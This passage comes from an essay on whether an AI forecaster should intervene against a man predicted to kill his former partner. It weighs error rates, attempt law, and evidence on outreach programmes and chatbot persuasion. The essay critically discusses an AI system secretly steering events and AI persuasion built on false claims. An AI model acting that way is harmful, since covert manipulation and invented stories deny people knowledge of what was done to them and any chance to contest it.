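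A forecaster needs a high probability of harm as well as evidence that is sensitive to the individual. The test that was right about 99 per cent of people would probably have cleared any particular killer if he had been harmless, but killers are so rare that only 0.5 per cent of the people it flagged were killers.

Slobogin's rules of evidence are almost the opposite of Thomson's. He would make the government prove risk with tested statistical estimates, because their error rates are known. Judges and jurors seem to give too much weight to an expert's individual judgement, perhaps because it sounds more personal, although it is usually less accurate than those estimates. The person facing detention could answer with any evidence about himself. This division of the burden is sensible, and it would matter even more with a superintelligence, because a detailed account of Daniel's thoughts would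 be very persuasive in court even if no one had checked how often such accounts were right.

Mild measures need much less of this. Enoch and colleagues note that people aren't suspicious of statistics when they are used to allocate resources, or perhaps for some precautions against harm. A city could offer counselling to every gun owner going through a divorce without knowing anything about their minds. Unlike detention, the offer wouldn't accuse them or take anything away from them.

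### A thousand mistakes

A small error rate still produces many mistakes when a forecaster intervenes often. If a calibrated forecaster acts only on forecasts of 99 per cent, about one in 100 of the people it acts against would have done no harm. After 69 interventions, it will more likely than not have acted against at least one such person, and after 100,000, against about 1,000.

Defenders of the system could reply that the benefits grow just as fast. If the measure works half the time, the same 100,000 interventions prevent about 49,500 killings. Courts convict innocent people too, and few people think courts should close as a result. If each intervention is justified, it is hard to see why intervening more often would be wrong.

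But a jury can at least believe that the defendant is guilty. The people running this system would know in advance that about 1,000 of its targets were harmless, without knowing which ones. Because their policy would predictably burden innocent people, they would have a duty to plan for those people, for example by choosing measures that are easy to reverse.

Counting the mistakes doesn't show how bad they are. The next table applies each measure to 100,000 people whose risk is exactly at that measure's original threshold.

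| Measure and threshold | People who would have killed | People who would not have killed | Killings prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation, 0.2% | 200 | 99,800 | 100 |
| Taking the gun, 4% | 4,000 | 96,000 | 2,000 |
| Long detention, 80% | 80,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

Detention leads to by far the fewest mistakes, but they are much more serious than those of the other interventions. Most people would rather live in a city where a system started 99,800 needless conversations than in one where it needlessly locked up 20,000 people. The formula also leaves out a harm that everyone shares. To find people with a 0.2 per cent risk, the system has to watch everyone else too, and nobody could be sure that a friendly message wasn't a response to a forecast.

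The mistakes may also be concentrated in particular groups. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 people write violent fiction, and the system is wrong about half of them and right about everyone else. It has still made 1,000 mistakes and is right 99 per cent of the time, but half of the writers it acts against are harmless. Different judges make different mistakes, so a person misjudged by one may be judged correctly by another, whereas a single system would misjudge the same kind of person everywhere. Evaluators would therefore have to check its calibration within many groups, including some that nobody had previously thought of as groups.

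### Confidence and the power to choose

If a forecaster's confidence rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the number of harmless people among every 100 they act against falls from ten to one. Greater confidence does not change the fact that the other 99, who would have killed if left alone, could still have decided not to.

The formula leaves out this difference unless someone adds it. Suppose a call from Daniel's sister and a drug in his coffee would be equally likely to prevent the killing, and either would cause him discomfort scored at 0.1. Both have a threshold of 0.2 per cent, even though the call would give him a reason to change his mind and the drug would change it directly. Someone could account for this by adding a penalty of 30 for taking the decision away from him. That would raise the drug's threshold to about 60 per cent, so the formula would still allow it at Monday's forecast of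 90 per cent. A penalty of 50 would rule the drug out at any level of confidence.

The forecast doesn't determine how much Daniel's power to choose is worth, or whether anything may outweigh it. Someone has to decide both before the probability can settle what to do. If nothing may outweigh it, giving him the drug is wrong even at 99.9 per cent confidence. The call from his sister still treats him as someone who can choose otherwise at that level of confidence, because what happens on Friday depends on what he decides after talking to her.

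## When and how could a forecaster step in and leave the decision with the person?

Whether Daniel still gets to choose on Friday depends much more on when and how the forecaster acts than on how confident it is. Confidence matters when the forecaster is deciding whether to act at all. But at any level of confidence, a call from Daniel's sister leaves the decision to him, while a drug in his coffee doesn't.

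### The chance to turn back

Lawyers call a would-be criminal's chance to change his mind the *locus poenitentiae*, or place of repentance. How long he has depends on when an attempt legally begins. Under the older proximity tests, a court asks how close the defendant came to finishing the crime. Under the Model Penal Code, it asks whether he has taken a "substantial step" towards it. *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, a textbook chapter, describes this as a shift in focus from what remains to be done to what the defendant has already done.

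The step must strongly support the conclusion that he meant to commit the crime. H2O's *MPC 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, an online copy of the rule, lists examples such as lying in wait for the victim, following her or scouting the planned scene of the crime. If Daniel hid outside his former partner's house with the gun, that could count as an attempt. Under a strict proximity test, it might not count until he aimed the gun.

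A case very like Daniel's has divided legal scholars. Batey, in *Attempt and Reckless Endangerment in Saul Bellow's Herzog*, took it from Bellow's novel. A divorced man collects a loaded gun from his dead father's home, drives to his ex-wife's house, watches her from the bushes and turns away. Batey asked four scholars whether a prosecutor should charge him with attempted murder:

- William Pizzi thought a court could convict him under the Code but shouldn't.
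- Gideon Yaffe would convict him because he set out resolved to kill, and thought turning away should at most reduce his sentence.
- Michael Cahill agreed that it was an attempt, but would excuse him for giving it up.
- John Hasnas denied that it was an attempt at all.

Hasnas, in *Attempt, Preparation, and Harm*, compares this man with a forlorn ex-husband who hides in the same bushes hoping for a glimpse of her. The two look identical from outside, so under the Code the forlorn man's freedom depends on persuading a jury about his thoughts. Hasnas would require conduct that would alarm an ordinary observer. A superintelligence might tell the two men apart, but that wouldn't fully answer Hasnas's objection, because people can protect themselves from a false charge by staying away from forbidden acts but can't easily disprove an official's claim about what they were thinking.

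The Code's defence for someone who gives up his plan applies only if he does so completely and voluntarily. It doesn't cover someone who postpones the crime, switches to a similar victim, or gives up because capture has become more likely. English law has no such defence.

Larry Alexander and Ferzan would leave more room to turn back. They wouldn't count an act as an attempt until the person has set off something he believes he can no longer control, because people change their minds up to the last moment. In *Attempts and Renunciations*, Lippke prefers a "buffer zone" around serious harms. The state could charge anyone who entered it, but would have to acquit him if he showed that he had turned back through his own reason and will, even if his motive wasn't moral. Lippke concedes that someone the police interrupt can seldom prove he was about to stop.

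These rules give a forecaster a reason to speak to Daniel early. If it speaks to him on Monday, he has taken no step towards the crime and needs no defence. Once he is in the bushes, leaving because he learns that someone is watching doesn't count as voluntary withdrawal under the Code.

### The last safe moment

The last safe moment is the latest time an intervener can still reliably prevent the harm. A police force short of officers may have to act against Daniel on Monday, but a superintelligence could wait much longer, perhaps until he was at her gate.

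There is a good case for waiting until then. About one in ten men with Daniel's forecast would drop the idea on their own, and they would never face an intervention. The forecast would also improve, since by Thursday night it could take into account whether he had met his old friend. If he did set out with the gun, a court would have an act to examine as well as a prediction.

But even an intervention that works reliably can sometimes fail, which puts the victim at risk. Suppose a forecaster waits until the last moment with 100 men like Daniel, and its interventions fail once in 50 times. Ten men give up by themselves, the forecaster tries to stop the other 90, and about two women die. If it instead talks to all 100 men on Monday, and this works as well as in the earlier example, only eight go ahead. Trying to stop those eight at the last moment, with the same failure rate, would lead to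 about one death for every 600 men it talks to.

Waiting can also be worse for Daniel. On Wednesday, an officer could knock on his door and collect the gun from a cupboard. On Friday night, officers would face an armed man outside a house and might shoot him. Even if nobody was hurt, he could go to prison for many years for an attempt that a conversation might have prevented. Waiting would also mean watching him closely all week and using his former partner as unwitting bait.

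It therefore makes sense to delay force but not conversation, because the measures need different amounts of time. Talking works slowly, so it might have to start by Tuesday or Wednesday. A judge needs a day or two to consider whether to take the gun. Officers only need to be near her house before he arrives.

### Three tests

Three tests help show how much of the decision a measure leaves with Daniel: whether it influences him through his own reasons, whether he knows about it, and whether he can contest it.

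| Measure | Does it work through his reasons? | Does he know about it? | Can he contest it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving him reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes, by arguing back |
| Telling him the forecast | Yes, if he can think about it calmly | Yes | Yes, if he also hears what it is based on |
| Offering help | Yes | Yes, if the offer is honest about its purpose | Yes, by refusing |
| Warning his former partner | No | Only if someone tells him | Only if someone tells him |
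| Guarding her | Only if the guard deters him | If the guard is visible | Partly |
| Removing the gun | No | Yes | Yes, though perhaps only afterwards |
| Silently rearranging events | No | No | No |

Giving reasons passes all three tests, but a very persuasive system could abuse it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. In a trial described by The Spokesman-Review, chatbots were about half as persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts. That is mildly reassuring, but the claimed facts may be false. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive AI arguments tend to be the least accurate. A system that frightened Daniel with an invented story would be exploiting his reasoning. A fair check is whether its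 words would still move him if he knew whether they were true and why it had chosen them.

Telling Daniel the forecast lets him correct a mistake in it, such as the assumption that he still has a gun he has already sold. He might also defy it or despair. A forecast of what he will do if nobody steps in is easier to hear than "you will kill her," which sounds like a verdict. It is also more accurate, because somebody has already stepped in by telling him.

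The measures that protect Daniel's former partner mostly fail the first test, but this hardly counts against them. She is entitled to decide how to keep herself safe, and a guard at her door burdens him no more than a new lock would. Warning her harms him more because it changes what she thinks of him, so he should normally learn of the warning and have a chance to answer it, but telling him should wait if it might lead him to look for her elsewhere.

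Removing the gun also bypasses his reasons, but he can see what has happened and object, and a gun-removal order gives him a hearing. He has lost the easiest way to kill her, but he can still make up his own mind about her.

### Hidden steering

Suppose the system acts without telling Daniel. It arranges an extra shift for him on Friday and a cheap holiday for his former partner, and delays his train in case he decides to go anyway, so he never meets her. Unlike the God Machine, the system hasn't interfered with his mind. He has also lost much less than he would in a cell, and if he could choose between the two, he might well prefer the delayed train.

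Yet steering him secretly may be less respectful than restraining him openly. Officers who detain him have to tell him why, and he can reply that they are wrong. Delaying his train treats him as an obstacle to manage and gives him no reason he could accept or reject. It also leaves him falsely believing that he missed her by bad luck. Because nobody has spoken to him about his anger, he may try again next week, and the system may have to keep steering him for years.

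It treats his former partner badly too. She goes on holiday without knowing that a man may want to kill her, so she can't decide whether to move, tell her family or go to the police.

A system that could secretly rearrange most of Daniel's week would dominate him in Pettit's sense, and he could not object to changes he didn't know about. One objection is that ordinary people often intervene without saying so. Daniel's sister might invite him to dinner on Friday because she is worried, and few people would call that disrespectful. But he can decline or ask her what is going on, and she can't control his trains and his job.

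Hidden steering might still be justified in an emergency. If Daniel is already on his way and only a delayed train can save her, the system should delay the train, then tell him and a reviewer what it did. If it could never risk telling him, that would be a strong sign that it should have used another method.

### Does offering help work?

The READI Chicago programme provides some of the best evidence about offering help to people at high risk of violence. It used a lottery to offer men an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change their patterns of thinking. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,456 men whom an algorithm, outreach workers or prison and jail staff had picked out. Fifty-five per cent of the men offered a place started the programme. In the comparison group, there were 11 shooting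 and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months.

The programme did not significantly change the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, an index of three measures of serious violence. UChicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023) reports that arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65 per cent among participants. After a correction for testing several outcomes, there was a 13 per cent chance of seeing a fall that large if the programme had done nothing. Participants were victims of shootings and homicides 12 per cent less often, but police arrested them 11 per cent more often for other serious violence. Neither difference was statistically significant.

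The results were much better for men referred by outreach workers. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent and their victimisations by 43 per cent, and both results remained statistically significant after the correction. The falls were largest among men the algorithm also rated as high risk. Outreach workers may have known who was ready to accept help, which a risk score doesn't measure. A forecaster deciding what to offer Daniel would need to predict how he would respond as well as how dangerous he was.

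Bhatt and colleagues estimate that READI's benefits were at least four times its costs, largely because shootings are so costly. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)* emphasises the lack of a significant effect on serious violence overall. Both descriptions are accurate, so the programme is promising but unproven.

Interviews suggest that READI may have prevented violence by making participants better at choosing how to act. Grewal, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?*, analysed interviews with 99 current and former participants, 63 per cent of whom described becoming better at noticing and managing their own thoughts and feelings. Many had learned to pause when angry and think about the consequences before acting. One man said that being angry didn't mean he had to do angry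 things, because "I have a choice". Outreach workers helped find former participants they had stayed in touch with, so the interviews probably over-represent men who liked the programme.

In focused deterrence, police and community members tell likely offenders that further violence will bring a firm response, and that help is available if they want it. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) reviewed 50 evaluations and found 23 per cent less crime in the groups that received the programme than in comparison groups. The reduction was 16 per cent in the nine randomised trials, whose results are less likely to be inflated. The effects were largest for gang and group violence, but it is unclear which part of the programme causes the reduction.

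This approach does fairly well on the three tests because it warns people openly and lets them respond. But fear of arrest is a poorer reason to hold back than concern for the victim. Police in High Point, North Carolina, adapted the method to domestic violence, but they identified people from arrests and calls to the police, so Daniel would not have been on their lists.

Other outreach programmes have had mixed results. *Gun Violence Exposure and the Perceived Need to Carry a Firearm* cites a study of Baltimore's Safe Streets that found no lasting fall in shootings. It also cites a Chicago programme whose graduates were 73 per cent less likely to be arrested for a violent crime, though men who finish a programme may differ from those who drop out.

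### Could a chatbot talk him out of it?

None of these programmes works in four days. A single conversation might, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect it to cut the risk of a killing from 90 per cent to 8 per cent, as it does in the invented example.

In the most relevant trial, *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour after moderators had removed their insulting or threatening comments. Of the 893 who agreed, some went into a comparison group that didn't talk to the chatbot. Many of those who did talk to it seemed sincere, and some expressed remorse. But the researchers found no significant change over the following month in how toxic their comments were or how often moderators removed them.

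The opening approach made a large difference to the conversations:

| | Asked about the removed comment | Asked about online behaviour in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed to take part | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

A blunt opening may therefore make Daniel more likely to answer but also more likely to answer angrily, while a gentler one risks getting no answer. The users with the worst records were also the most hostile. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old, so a current model might do better.

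Conversations with AI have changed beliefs more reliably than behaviour. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) ran two randomised trials with 811 and 838 Americans. In the first, a chatbot reduced polarisation over support for Ukraine by about 20 percentage points. In the second, it did about as well as paid humans or a written text, but improved some measures of how people felt about the other side.

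*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot conversations in the days after the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief in conspiracy theories about each event fell by about seven points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who chatted about something else. In the Kirk experiment, support for political violence did not change, perhaps because it was already very low. The result is therefore weak evidence about someone who wants to hurt another person, and no trial covered here tested a chatbot on anyone planning to kill.

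### Daniel's week

An open and graduated response would begin with the measures that leave Daniel the most choice, and add others only if new evidence justified them. It would also protect his former partner from the start, because a conversation might fail.

On Monday, the system tells Daniel that he might harm his former partner and explains why. It says that nothing is settled and that he can end the conversation whenever he likes. It asks whether it has any facts wrong. It offers him an appointment with a counsellor that evening, suggests that he leave the gun with his sister for a few weeks, and tells him what may happen if the danger remains. His former partner hears about the risk the same day, because a 90 per cent risk is too high to rely on a conversation alone. She decides whether to stay with a friend or have officers nearby.

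By Tuesday the system has learned something from Daniel's response to the conversation. An 8 per cent risk after a conversation is an average that could cover two very different groups. Perhaps nine men in ten calm down and their risk falls to 1 per cent, while the tenth doesn't and his remains at 71 per cent (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.08). The system takes further action only against the tenth man. If Daniel is one of the nine, his former partner still keeps her protection for as long as she needs it. The system shouldn't treat hanging up as proof that he intends harm, since plenty of harmless people would do the same.

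Suppose Daniel is the tenth man. The system passes its evidence to the police, who ask a judge for a temporary order to remove the gun. On Wednesday officers collect the gun, give him the reasons in writing and tell him how to challenge them. His risk falls again but doesn't disappear, because he still has a car and kitchen knives.

On Thursday the system could ask his old friend to ring him, as long as the friend is free to say who suggested it. The system then makes a new forecast. If the danger has passed, the police can ask the judge to end the order early.

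On Friday, if the danger remains, officers wait visibly near the home of Daniel's former partner, or she stays somewhere he can't find her. Daniel is free to go to work and come home. If he sets out towards her with a knife, officers stop him on the way, after he has done something a court can examine but before he can reach her. If he turns back before they stop him, they let him go home and ask his sister to visit him. Officers would detain him before he took such a step only if the threat was immediate and nothing milder could protect her, and then for hours rather than months.

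On Saturday the system gives Daniel a full account of what it and the police did, including anything it withheld for her safety, so he can challenge it.
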